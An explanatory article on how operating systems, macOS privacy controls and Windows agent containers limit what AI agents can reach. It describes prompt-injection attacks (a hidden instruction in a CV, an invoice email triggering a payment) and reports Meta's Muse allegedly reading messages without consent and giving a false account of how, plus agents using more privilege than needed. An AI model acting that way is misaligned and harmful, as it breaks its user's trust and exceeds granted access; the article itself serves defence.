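# What operating systems, browsers and credential stores let AI agents do

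## Why does an AI agent start with its user's access, and what can limit it?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as running a command or clicking a button, and ordinary software called the harness carries them out. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools. It then runs the tool named in the model's reply, returns the result to the model, and repeats these steps until the task ends. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files and run commands. Other agents, such as the open-source assistant OpenClaw, also handle their users' email, calendars and online accounts.

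A model can't reach anything on the computer by itself. Shivam explained in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* (2026) that even a model that runs locally can access files only through the tools that the agent software, or harness, offers it. An agent's abilities therefore depend on its harness, which the operating system treats like any other program the user has started. Desktop systems give such programs access to most of what the user can reach. That default is decades older than AI agents, and much of the protection that vendors now build for agents is meant to narrow it.

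### How a program gets its access

An operating system keeps an account for each person who uses the computer and records who may read or change each file. On Linux, every process (a running program) carries numeric user and group IDs. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls files and hardware) compares those IDs with the file's permissions. According to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)*, a process started by another process receives copies of its parent's IDs. It normally keeps them when it loads a different program, but a few specially marked programs switch to other IDs. These IDs also help determine which other running programs the process may interrupt or stop. macOS and Windows follow the same general pattern, with additions of their own.

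Suppose a web developer opens a terminal in the folder that holds a website's code and starts a coding agent to fix a broken menu. The terminal runs under the developer's account, and so do the harness and every command it runs. The repair needs perhaps a dozen files, but the same account can also open the SSH keys that log in to the company's servers, the file where the browser keeps its login cookies, and the tax returns in the documents folder. The kernel receives the same user ID with each request, so it treats them all the same way. Starting the agent in the website's folder doesn't limit its access, because the current folder only determines where the system starts looking for a file.

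On a Mac, the developer may see a permission prompt before the agent reaches some of this, because TCC (Transparency, Consent and Control), the macOS system that decides which apps may access private data, adds checks beyond the account's own permissions. Still, *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) lists a lot within reach on an ordinary desktop: browser cookies, SSH keys, access tokens for online services, code repositories, personal files and connections to internal company systems.

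### Ambient authority and least privilege

Security researchers call this kind of access ambient authority. A program has it because of the account it runs under, whether or not the task needs it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user", and compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone considered worthy. Unix file permissions work this way. To open a file, a program gives the file's name and no credential, and the request succeeds or fails. The request doesn't indicate on whose behalf the program is acting.

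A system that keeps a list of permitted users with each file needs stable names to put on the list. Miller and colleagues explain that processes come and go constantly, so designers listed user accounts instead, because administrators can enumerate people and reason about them. The drawback is that every program a person runs gets that person's rights.

Any program that the developer downloads and runs has the same reach as an agent, and malicious software has long exploited this. But an agent is harder to predict than an ordinary program. The code of a photo editor largely fixes in advance what the editor will do with the files it can open, while an agent picks its actions as it goes, partly based on what it has just read. Sharma and Shah (2026) similarly argue in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* that existing permission systems assume users and services with known privileges and stable intentions,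 while an agent's behaviour may change over time.

The standard remedy is the principle of least privilege, under which every program should run with only the access its job requires. Applying it means giving few programs access to few resources. An SSH key that every program in the account can read violates the principle because too many programs have access to it, even if the developer has only one key.

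*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) says that few systems achieve this in practice, and that agents often choose a higher-privilege tool when a lower-privilege one would do. This is difficult partly because nobody knows at the start exactly what a task will require. The agent repairing the menu may find that the fault is in a shared library outside the website's folder. A limit strict enough to block access to that library would stop the repair, but a loose one would again give the agent more access than it needs.

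### How much of the access an agent uses

Huang and colleagues measured the gap between what a desktop exposes and what tasks on it use. Their main project, TClone, quickly copies a live desktop so that an agent can work in a copy and the user can discard the result. To show why confinement is feasible, they recorded activity on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 open-ended desktop tasks in browsers, office programs, media players and programming tools. They counted the files that programs opened and the kinds of system call (requests to the kernel, for instance to open a file or start another process) that programs made. They then compared everything available on an unconfined machine with what a person used to do a task and what an agent named Agent S3 used on the same task.

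The unconfined machine exposed more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files. The people and the agent each used roughly a quarter of the calls and orders of magnitude fewer files than it exposed.

This is good evidence that routine desktop tasks do not need the whole account, but weaker evidence about how much harm a tighter limit would prevent, because every file counts equally. A large share of the files on any computer are program components that nobody would mind an agent reading, while an SSH key counts as just one file. The remaining quarter of the system calls must also include those for reading files, writing files and using the network, since browser tasks need all three, and these are enough to leak or destroy data. Reducing access to files therefore seems more valuable than reducing system calls, provided that the agent loses access to the files containing secrets.

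The measurement also covers one agent on benchmark tasks. Huang and colleagues turn their recordings of human use into an allowlist for each application, which blocks anything not listed, and they acknowledge that these lists are incomplete. Agents use Python scripts and programs that generate mouse clicks, which people doing the same task do not use. Huang and colleagues use a separate policy for installing software and changing system settings, because these tasks need irregular access across the whole disk. Their evaluation focuses on speed and memory and does not measure how many tasks an agent can still complete under the narrower lists.

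### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Surplus access would matter less if an agent acted only on its user's instructions. The main reason to doubt that it will is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in a page, file or message and wrongly treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV against a job's requirements. The candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model approves it.

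The title refers to an older attack, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a command in the database behind it. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack, because a database treats commands and data differently and a properly written query keeps them apart. A language model has no such separation, and receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV as one stretch of text from which it predicts what comes next. Developers try to detect planted instructions, train models to give them less weight, or mark outside text as data. David C expects such measures to make attacks harder, but thinks it quite possible that none will ever stop them completely. He therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker may gain the use of any tool the model can call, and to constrain those tools with safeguards that do not rely on a model. One simple rule in the article, from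 an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privilege than that person.

David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated source code into runnable programs, had permission to save usage statistics in a system folder, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with the output.

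Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the system, and no way to indicate which one it meant to use for a given file. The engineers first added a way for the compiler to switch between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise their holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file unless the user already had one.

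An agent is in the compiler's position, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) names three complications: the agent's decisions depend on the prompt and vary by chance, the authority passes through a chain of people, programs and services, and the hostile request arrives inside a document or email instead of as an explicit command. The first weakens Hardy's remedy, because planted text may cause a model with two capabilities to use the wrong one, whereas a compiler uses each where its code directs. Capabilities still help, but mainly when someone has decided beforehand which ones the agent should not hold at all.

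### Four places where a rule can sit

Suppose the developer wants the agent to repair the menu but not publish anything to the live site. That rule can go in four places.

| Where the rule sits | Form it could take | What enforces it | Could the agent ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | A sentence in the prompt | Only the model's own compliance | Yes |
| The harness | A setting that refuses the publishing command | The harness, before it runs a tool | Not by choice, but an action may fall outside the rule's wording |
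| The operating system | A sandbox in which the SSH key is unreadable | The kernel | No, short of a flaw or a gap in coverage |
| The remote service | A credential that does not permit publishing | The service's own computers | No, unless it finds a stronger credential |

Written instructions have some effect, since models usually follow them. But as Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, security guidance in an agent's instruction files relies entirely on the model to follow it, so anything the model reads later can override it.

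A harness rule is firmer than an instruction to the model because ordinary code enforces it. Anthropic states in the documentation for its program Claude Code that the program, not the model, enforces permission rules, so instructions affect what the model attempts but not what the program allows. Claude Code compares each proposed action with its rules, then refuses it, asks the user or lets it run. The comparison is the weak point, because a rule about a command matches the command's text. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form the model usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program that the command starts.

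Where the harness runs on the computer also affects what an agent can access. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw and three similar agents all enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text. In such a design, anything that gets past the harness's own checks can use the access of the account the agent runs under, unless a sandbox surrounds the whole agent.

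The operating system can supply that sandbox, a boundary on what a process can read, write or connect to. The kernel enforces it from outside the agent, so the prompt does not affect the result. A sandbox may not cover everything the agent does. According to University of Vermont guidance on Claude Code, the built-in sandbox covers shell commands and every process they start, but not the agent's own file-reading tool, which only the harness's rules restrain. Someone also has to write the policy, the list of what the sandbox allows and refuses. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), in which developers declare the limits and Windows enforces them. Without such a policy, the kernel enforces only the account's ordinary permissions, which let the agent read the key. The kernel also cannot distinguish a good edit from a bad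 one in a file that the task requires.

A remote service, such as a code host or a bank, decides whether to allow an agent's request, using computers that the agent does not control. It often checks a token, a revocable digital pass that permits a set of actions called its scope. The agent may use authority that the user has delegated to it, or it may have its own identity, which an administrator can give fewer rights. In both cases, the service checks the credential but not the reason for the request.

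*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* illustrates the consequence with a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out the restriction that the task was only to read. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The service has correctly identified the caller, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the request. If the credential had permitted only reading, the service would have refused the payment despite both agents' mistakes.

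## What can an agent read and control on a Mac?

macOS checks more than the user's account before it opens a file for an agent. Suppose the coding agent repairing the website's menu looks for a missing image and tries to open a tax return in the Documents folder. Unix permissions, System Integrity Protection, the App Sandbox and TCC can each block the request.

### One file request, layer by layer

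The kernel checks the account against the file's permissions, as Linux does, and against any access control list. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and security* (2025) describes these lists as a refinement of the permissions. The developer owns the tax return, so the request passes. No later layer can allow a request that fails here. The same website's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) explains that privacy settings work on top of permissions and can't override them. So even with Full Disk Access, the broadest privacy permission, an agent running in the developer's account can't read files that are private to a colleague's account on the same Mac.

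System Integrity Protection (SIP) prevents even root, the administrator account that ordinary permissions don't restrict, from changing macOS's own files. An agent therefore can't change them even if its user types in an administrator password. SIP doesn't protect the user's personal documents, such as tax returns.

The App Sandbox applies only to apps whose makers adopt it, which Apple requires for apps in the Mac App Store. A sandboxed app can freely use its own storage folder, called a container. Most other access requires either a choice by the user or an entitlement, which is a right that Apple's code-signing system attaches to the app. Terminal doesn't run in the App Sandbox, so the App Sandbox doesn't block the request either. Meta's agent app Muse doesn't run in it either, according to the Mac developer Reece (2026) in *Muse privacy and trust*. Some harness makers sandbox the commands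 their coding agents run, using a macOS mechanism called Seatbelt, but this is separate from the App Sandbox.

TCC may stop an agent from accessing certain places on a Mac. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) lists the protected places in macOS 26 (Tahoe) as the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, iCloud Drive and other cloud storage, removable and network volumes, and Time Machine backups. If an app without Full Disk Access tries to access one of these on its own initiative, macOS shows a consent prompt and adds the app to the Files & Folders list, with a switch for that place. Both listing a folder's contents and opening a file count as access. The same website's *Privacy: Files & Folders or Full Disk Access?* (2026) traces this process in the system log using Insent, a small test app that requests a listing of Documents and then opens a random text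 file there.

That list of places doesn't include the hidden folder where SSH keys normally sit, or a project folder elsewhere in the user's home folder. TCC would thus ask the developer about the tax return but not about the key to the company's servers. (Passwords in the Keychain, Apple's credential store, have separate protection.)

macOS 27 (Golden Gate), the 2026 version, protects more of the data that apps store. Apple's release notes, which The Eclectic Light Company's *What just changed in XProtect?* (2026) quotes, describe two changes. When an app reaches into the containers of another developer's apps, macOS now refuses without asking, and the user has to allow the access in the Privacy & Security settings. XProtect, Apple's built-in malware defence, may also restrict app data that malicious software commonly targets.

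A Mac user quoted in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* discovered the new protection when Terminal could no longer open Firefox's profile folder, and describes the protected apps as hand-picked. The makers of BrowserFairy, a tool that opens links in the right browser profile, now have to ask users to restore its access to Chrome, Firefox, Brave and Edge. The change also puts a barrier between the developer's agent and the browser's login cookies, which any program in the account could previously access.

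### Access that the settings don't show

macOS treats some of the user's own actions as consent. If the user picks a file in an app's Open window, drags it onto the app or double-clicks it, the app gets access without a prompt. *Privacy: protected folders* (2026), also from The Eclectic Light Company, explains that the Open window runs as a separate process with automatic approval.

The kernel records this access in an attribute on the folder, outside TCC. According to *Privacy: How locations are protected* (2026), from the same website, the attribute overrides TCC's settings, so Files & Folders can show an app's access as switched off while the app still has it. The website describes this as part of the design, not a bug. An app can also have this access without appearing in the list. A passage quoted in *Privacy & Security Settings Don't Show Intent-Based Access* describes the access as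 apparently permanent, because removing it takes an obscure Terminal command.

This matters most for agents that come as desktop apps. A user might choose the Documents folder in the agent's Open window for one task and later turn off the agent's Documents switch. The settings screen would then show access as off, but the agent could still read the folder.

### Which app answers for an agent in a terminal?

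The prompt about the tax return would name Terminal, not the agent. A command-line program has no windows in which to ask for consent, so TCC follows what The Eclectic Light Company calls the attribution chain to find the graphical app responsible for the program. *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) gives the example of a command tool that indexes documents. TCC applies an indexing app's permissions if that app starts the tool, and Terminal's if the user runs the same command there.

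The same rule appears in the manual for macos-messages, a command-line tool that reads the Messages database. If the tool can't open the database, the manual suggests checking that the *terminal* is in the Full Disk Access list, is switched on there, and has been restarted since the switch was turned on.

TCC cannot give a coding agent less access than the other command-line programs in the same terminal. Many people give Terminal Full Disk Access to stop the permission prompts, perhaps years before they install an agent. Any agent they later start there can read their mail, messages and browsing history without another prompt. TCC keeps a separate record for each app, so one remedy is to run the agent from a second terminal app without that access. For the same reason, an agent may have different access when a code editor starts it than when Terminal does.

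Users can find it hard to tell which layer of protection has blocked an action. In *How can a local AI agent use MLX/Metal unattended on macOS*, a post on Apple's developer forum, someone who edits video with OpenAI's Codex describes limiting it to chosen project folders and an external drive to avoid giving it Full Disk Access. Ordinary scripts and video tools then ran without prompts, but speech transcription couldn't reach the graphics processor it needed from inside Codex's sandbox. The user asked whether the cause was that sandbox, the App Sandbox, TCC or something else. Transcription worked once the user approved running it outside Codex's sandbox, which points to that sandbox as the cause. A new permission in the Mac's privacy settings would probably not have helped.

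### What each permission opens

The Privacy & Security settings hold separate permissions for files, for the screen and for control of other apps.

| Permission | What it opens | What it does not open by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Files & Folders | Particular places, such as Desktop or Documents | The databases of Mail and Messages, or Safari's history |
| Full Disk Access | Files across the Mac, including the data of Mail, Messages, Safari and Home, Time Machine backups and some administrative settings | Files that Unix permissions deny, or control of other apps |
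| Accessibility | Other apps' windows and controls, and keyboard input | Protected files, screen recording, or typing in protected password fields |
| Screen Recording | Whatever other apps show on the screen, and the titles of their windows | Clicking or typing |
| Automation | Scripted commands to another app | Apps that the user has not approved for it |

An app can't obtain Full Disk Access through its code or an entitlement, so the user has to grant it in System Settings, according to Shivam. The name is somewhat misleading because the permission covers a particular set of folders. Apple doesn't publish the full list, according to Fileside (2024), which makes a file manager. The folders Fileside could identify mostly belong to Apple's own apps and include messages, cookies, Safari history and phone call records. In 2024, mail stored by another company's mail program might not have had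 this protection.

An agent that is refused Full Disk Access can still read information such as messages if it has Screen Recording and Accessibility. An agent that works through windows and buttons usually needs both, because Screen Recording lets it see them and Accessibility lets it click them. It can't open the Messages database with these permissions, but it can open the Messages app, scroll through a conversation and read it from the screen.

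Automation lets one app send commands to another. Apple's *Mac User Guide* gives the example of an app that uses Reminders to set up a reminder. The risk is that the second app may have more access than the first, as the compiler in Hardy's story had more than its user. When Reece tried having an app without Full Disk Access send commands to Terminal, macOS asked the user whether to let the app control Terminal. This protection depends on the user understanding that permission to control Terminal may include access to everything Terminal can read.

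Organisations that manage their employees' Macs can set some of these permissions centrally. According to Apple's documentation, they can specify which apps get Full Disk Access but can't restrict Files & Folders. In macOS 27 they can also choose default permissions for an app, including Accessibility, the camera and the microphone. Apple says the employee sees a single prompt with the organisation's name and its reason. The defaults apply if the employee selects Allow, while Not Now leads to the ordinary prompts, one by one. macOS 27 also moved the TCC database to a protected location, so malicious software with Full Disk Access can no longer edit a user's privacy settings.

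### The dispute over Muse

In August 2026 OpenAI released an optional feature that lets ChatGPT's Mac app read, summarise, write and send text messages. It requires Full Disk Access, as Lung (2026) reported in *Apple to tighten Mac data controls against AI agents and third-party apps*. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them, such as a request to summarise a conversation. That limit depends on OpenAI, because Full Disk Access lets the app read the whole message database. The privacy company Proton objected that the feature also affects people who never use ChatGPT, because their messages are stored on the Macs of people they write to.

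Meta's Muse faced a more serious accusation a month later. Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc., reported that Muse had read his messages although Full Disk Access was off. He asked Muse how it had got them, and it replied that it was syncing his notifications, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*. He came to suspect that Muse was receiving previews of incoming messages. On 28 September, AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) went further and accused Muse of uploading past and present messages to Meta's cloud against the user's instructions.

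Meta denied it. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, said Muse can read message content only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access and a Messages connector inside Muse. David Singleton, another Meta executive, said even a bug in the app couldn't bypass these protections. He also said Muse's output to Aten about what it had done was false.

Reece tested the claim by adding code that tries to open the Messages database to his own Mac app, which also runs outside the App Sandbox. macOS blocked the app because it didn't have Full Disk Access. When he tried to go through Terminal, macOS showed the prompt described above, which Reece thought Aten would have noticed.

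These tests support Meta's account of what macOS normally allows, but they don't establish which settings were on when Muse read Aten's messages, and Reece concedes that it is very hard to reconstruct what went wrong. Muse's own explanation is poor evidence for either side, because a model can produce a plausible story about its software without any record of what the software did. Singleton's assurance is convincing for Full Disk Access, which macOS enforces. It is less convincing for the connector, a setting in Meta's own app, because once Full Disk Access is on, macOS no longer stops a faulty app from reading the messages.

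### Apple's notice and the macOS 27.3 beta

On 2 October Apple announced on its developer site that it would add controls to Full Disk Access so that users could grant it only "with very explicit user action" (quoted in Moren, 2026, *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS*). Apple said it was acting because some developers used the permission in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users' full understanding, and because the risk would grow as agents became more capable and autonomous. It also mentioned the privacy of the people users correspond with. The notice came days after the Muse dispute, but Apple named no app, and Shivam notes that it did not give Muse as its reason.

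Until then, according to International Business Times UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access*, when an app tried and failed to read a protected file, macOS recorded the attempt and could add the app to the Full Disk Access list with its switch off. The developer then only had to send the user to the list and ask for one click to turn the switch on.

The first beta of macOS 27.3, released on 3 November, contained the beginnings of a stricter procedure, but Apple had left it switched off. The second beta, released on 16 November, gave testers new controls, which change two permissions.

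One permission lets an app control other apps. Apple long called it Accessibility, then renamed it Device Control and Data Access in macOS 27. In macOS 27.2, this single setting also covers reading and sending email, editing contacts and photos, monitoring the keyboard and recording the screen, according to International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*. macOS 27.3 splits it into two permissions. Accessibility is again for assistive technology, such as software that lets a disabled person operate the Mac. System & App Protection Override is for other apps that need to bypass some protections to control apps or automate tasks.

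Under the override, the user can choose which apps an agent may control, such as Mail but not Messages. This restriction would also limit the damage from an instruction planted in an email, although the agent could still send mail. An indicator appears in the menu bar while one app controls another through the override.

The other is Full Disk Access, which remains available but now comes with a much more alarming screen. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* reports that the screen warns users that the Mac won't be able to protect their data from the app, and makes them review what the app could do, such as deleting or exporting all their data and viewing hidden photos. The procedure encourages users to grant access to particular folders instead of the whole Mac. Users can also require an app to ask each time it needs access, which gives them more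 control but adds to the prompts that people may learn to approve without reading.

According to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, Apple made exceptions for backup apps that use Full Disk Access and assistive apps that use Accessibility. Their developers can request entitlements that preserve the old behaviour for new installations. Apps of these kinds already known to Apple keep the old behaviour for now without an entitlement.

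The update also leaves all existing permissions in place, so an agent or terminal that already had Full Disk Access keeps it. Someone who gave Terminal this access years ago can install a new coding agent after the update, run it in Terminal, and never see the new warning. Users of such agents have to review their old permissions themselves.

Apple had not released macOS 27.3 by 1 December, when MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026) reported the third public beta. TuttoTech's *Sono disponibili le Beta 3 "per lo sviluppo" di iOS 27.3* (2026) predicts the finished version by mid-December, based on the previous year's schedule. The third beta removed some hidden options for turning off parts of the new protections, according to TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*. The beta also made granting access slightly easier, because the plus button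 now shows the apps that have recently asked for it.

### Do stronger warnings solve the problem?

Many of the complaints come from people who use no agents. Apple's October notice described Full Disk Access as a way to let backup apps work properly. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, called that nonsense. Only a handful of the apps with this permission on his Mac made backups, and the others included launchers, a news reader, Apple's own Pixelmator Pro and a football game. Voorhees agreed that agents pose a risk, but feared that Apple would restrict useful software to contain it. His list also supports Apple's worry, because a football game has little need to read a user's mail.

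Testers of the second beta objected most to the menu-bar indicator, which they couldn't dismiss. It appears even for apps that move and resize windows, and people may run those apps all day. An indicator that is nearly always present also gives little warning when an agent starts to control something.

The developer Wojciech Kulik counted nine clicks to grant the override. The user sees a large red warning symbol and has to confirm several risks separately. *macOS 27.3: Apples neue Warnhinweise führen in die Irre*, an article on the German site ifun.de, reports Kulik's main criticism, which is that the warnings mix what the permission grants with what an app might do by misusing it. They mention personal files and bank and health websites where the user is logged in, although the permission gives no direct access to protected files. Apple shows the same warnings for apps from the Mac App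 Store, even though the App Sandbox greatly limits those apps' control over other apps.

Kulik is right about window managers, which have no reason to open a bank's website. The warning about websites is more accurate for agents. An agent that can operate the browser can use any site where its user is logged in, and prompt injection may misdirect it there. A single warning for both kinds of app will either overstate the danger of window managers or understate the danger of agents.

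Gruber made a broader objection in *The Mac Is a Power Tool* (2024), before desktop agents became common. He wanted most apps to run in a sandbox and to ask before using the camera or microphone, but he also wanted to be able to give trusted apps access to the whole file system without repeatedly confirming the same decision.

Other developers want narrower permissions more than fewer warnings. *macOS 27.3: Entwickler kritisieren Apples neue Zugriffsabfragen*, also on ifun.de, gives the example of a file-search tool that needs to know only where files are but may have to request permission to read them. An app that needs only window titles may have to request permission to record the screen. The developers propose permissions that allow only reading, expire after a set time or exclude certain folders, and they want apps to be able to declare in advance which folders they need.

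These proposals would help with agents too. A red warning may persuade a cautious user to refuse, but if the user approves the agent anyway, it gets the same access as before. A read-only permission would stop it from deleting anything. Apple's option to choose which folders and apps an agent can access is a partial step toward such limits. It would suit an assistant for text messages, if it covers the folder that holds the Messages database. When a researcher found an unfinished version of the folder permission in the first beta, the news site 9to5Mac cautioned that it was unclear whether that folder would be covered.

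## What can an agent read and control on Windows?

Windows normally lets a desktop program open the user's documents without asking. If the developer starts the coding agent in a Windows terminal and it tries to open the tax return in Documents, Windows shows no prompt like TCC's. The agent can open the file because the developer's account has permission to read it. Since 2025, Microsoft has built two ways to give an agent less access than its user: a separate Windows account for the agent, and containers that enforce a written policy.

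### Access control lists

Windows identifies each account and group by a security identifier (SID), a code that stays the same even if someone renames the account. When a person signs in, Windows creates an access token that lists the SIDs of the account and its groups. Normally, every program the person starts gets a copy of the token.

Each file and folder has an access control list. Each entry in the list allows or denies a SID certain rights, such as reading, writing or deleting. When a program tries to open a file, Windows compares the program's token with the list. Windows refuses if no entry allows the access, and a deny entry normally takes precedence over an allow entry. New files usually inherit their folder's entries.

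The access control lists on a user's profile, the personal folder under C:\Users, normally give access only to the owner, administrators and Windows itself. A colleague with an ordinary account on the same PC therefore can't open a tax return saved in the developer's profile, but any program that the developer runs can. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* points out that PowerShell, Python and other tools that an agent starts have the same access. If the developer starts the agent from a terminal opened as an administrator, the agent has administrator rights too.

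An access control list can give an agent different permissions from its user's only if the agent has its own SID, which both of Microsoft's approaches provide.

### The agent workspace

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the agent workspace, which the company began rolling out in November 2025 to Windows Insiders, who test unfinished versions of Windows. The workspace was used by Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls in ordinary apps. The agent runs under its own account in a separate Windows session with its own desktop, while the user keeps working in theirs. Windows treats the agent as another user, so a person who shuts down the PC during a task may see a warning that someone else is still using it.

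The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer.

An agent account has limited access to the user's profile, with an exception for six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. At first, turning the feature on gave agents read and write access to all six, and a user could withdraw that access only by turning the feature off. An update that Microsoft described on 5 December 2025 made Windows ask for consent by default when an agent requests files in these folders. Each agent also got a settings page with three choices: always allow, ask every time or never allow. The choice covers the six folders as a group, so a user can't use it to share Pictures but withhold Documents.

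The first version protected nearly the opposite of what TCC protects on a Mac. It let agents open Documents without asking the user, but the hidden folders that hold the SSH key and the browser's login cookies were not among the six folders they could open. For most developers, a stolen SSH key is more dangerous than stolen documents, so the separate account was useful even before Microsoft added the prompt.

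An agent account can still open any folder that all signed-in accounts may open, such as the public user folders. These may include a project folder that a developer created directly on drive C. The agent can also use every app installed for all users, but administrators can limit this by installing apps only for particular accounts. Microsoft said it would add stricter rules for agent accounts in later versions.

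A separate account suits an agent that sorts files or fills in forms in the background. It is less convenient for a coding agent, which shares a project, programming tools and settings with the developer and runs many short commands. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) can confine these commands without running them under another account.

### What an MXC policy contains

Microsoft previewed MXC at its Build conference on 2 June 2026 and made it generally available on 7 October. "An agent cannot be its own security authority," the company wrote in its October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*. Developers or administrators write the policy, which the agent doesn't control, so code the agent generates can't grant itself more access.

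The announcement gives an example similar to the broken menu, in which a coding agent is updating a website. The agent needs to read and write the site's code and use the development tools. It may also need to read the production server's configuration to understand how the site runs, but shouldn't change it. Without that limit, an agent might edit the configuration as the quickest way to finish, and break the live site.

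A policy for this task could look like this in outline:

```
filesystem
    readwritePaths:  C:\work\website
    readonlyPaths:   C:\work\server-config, C:\tools
network
    allowOutbound:   false
interface
    no access to the clipboard
    no windows on the user's desktop
```

Developers write the real file in JSON, a common format for structured data. The names of the file and network rules above come from a sample that Microsoft published with the preview, while the interface rules are paraphrased. The policy doesn't need to list the tax return or the SSH key, because it doesn't give the agent access to the folders that hold them.

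The three kinds of rule depend on each other. Server configuration files often contain passwords. The read-only rule stops the agent from changing such a file, but the agent can still read a password and send it elsewhere if it has a network connection. The ban on outgoing connections stops the agent from sending the password, but also from downloading a missing software library. Filtering by host is one of the most valuable parts of a policy because it lets a developer who needs the download permit a few hosts and refuse the rest.

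### How Windows enforces the policy

*MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) traces the preview's source code from the policy to the Windows functions that enforce it. The harness gives MXC a command and a policy. MXC chooses a type of container, translates the policy into restrictions that the container supports, runs the command and returns its output.

The default is a process container, which on Windows uses AppContainer to run a program with almost no access until something grants it more. MXC registers a name for the container, and Windows supplies a security identifier (SID) for it. Rules for files and particular hosts can then refer to that SID. The program still runs in the developer's own session.

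**Files.** The preview could enforce file rules in several ways and used the strongest one the computer supported. On recent versions of Windows, MXC can pass the whole policy to the operating system in a single call, and Windows builds the container. Otherwise, the standard version of MXC edits the access control lists of the files and folders named in the policy. It adds entries that let the container's SID read them, or read and write them, and removes the entries when the command ends. It also keeps a record on disk so that, after a crash, it can remove leftover entries the next time it starts. Holmwood calls this fallback blunt because it changes permissions on the user's real files to confine a temporary program.

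**Network.** An AppContainer has no internet access by default. If the policy allows a connection, MXC can add the Windows capability for it. For rules about particular hosts, its code creates Windows Firewall rules tied to the container's SID, so they don't affect other traffic on the computer.

**Interface.** MXC can use a job object, a Windows mechanism that limits a group of processes, to stop them from reading or writing the clipboard, sending fake keyboard input, changing the display settings or logging the user out. If the policy forbids windows altogether, the kernel also blocks the system calls that graphical programs use, so a hostile program has fewer system calls to search for flaws.

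MXC creates the program in a paused state and attaches the restrictions before letting it run, so no instruction runs without them. It also gives the program a fresh set of environment variables, the named values that programs normally inherit from whatever started them. Developers often keep access tokens in these variables, and an agent's command would otherwise receive them without opening any files.

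### Four types of container

The same policy format can control containers that differ greatly in strength. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* lists four types of container in the October release.

| Container | Files | Network | Clipboard and desktop | Identity | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Only what the policy opens | The policy can restrict it | The user's own, with restrictions from the policy | The user's account, with an added SID on Windows | Released for Windows, macOS and Linux |
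| Session | The agent account's files, plus folders shared with it | A separate account doesn't restrict it | Separate from the user's | A separate Windows account | Released for Windows only |
| WSL | A Linux file system, plus Windows folders passed in | The container's own network settings | Meant for development tools, not desktop work | Linux users inside the container | Released for Windows only |
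| Micro-VM | The virtual machine's files, plus those passed in | The virtual machine's own connection, if it has one | Separate from the user's | A separate operating system | Experimental |

Process containers start quickly, which matters for a coding agent that may run hundreds of short commands. They use Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux.

Session containers build on the idea behind the agent workspace. According to Holmwood, the preview created a new Windows account, shared the requested folders with it, started a session and ran the program there. Afterwards it stopped the session and deleted the account. The new account can't open the user's profile, the user's part of the Windows registry (the system's settings database) or secrets that Windows has encrypted for the user. Microsoft adds that a separate session protects against an agent that sends keystrokes to the user's windows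 or imitates their appearance. The company planned to start with sessions that had no desktop, but according to Clubic, agents could use graphical apps in session containers by October.

A policy that shares a folder also shares everything inside it, so sharing all of drive C would open nearly the entire computer to the agent. The preview contained a filter that dropped requests for whole drives, the Windows folder and a few other top-level locations. Its programmers called it an emergency measure that missed some cases, and wrote that the proper fix belonged in Windows itself. Holmwood also found no documentation of the new account's exact rights. If it had the rights of an ordinary account, the agent could also open whatever all signed-in users can open, as in the agent workspace.

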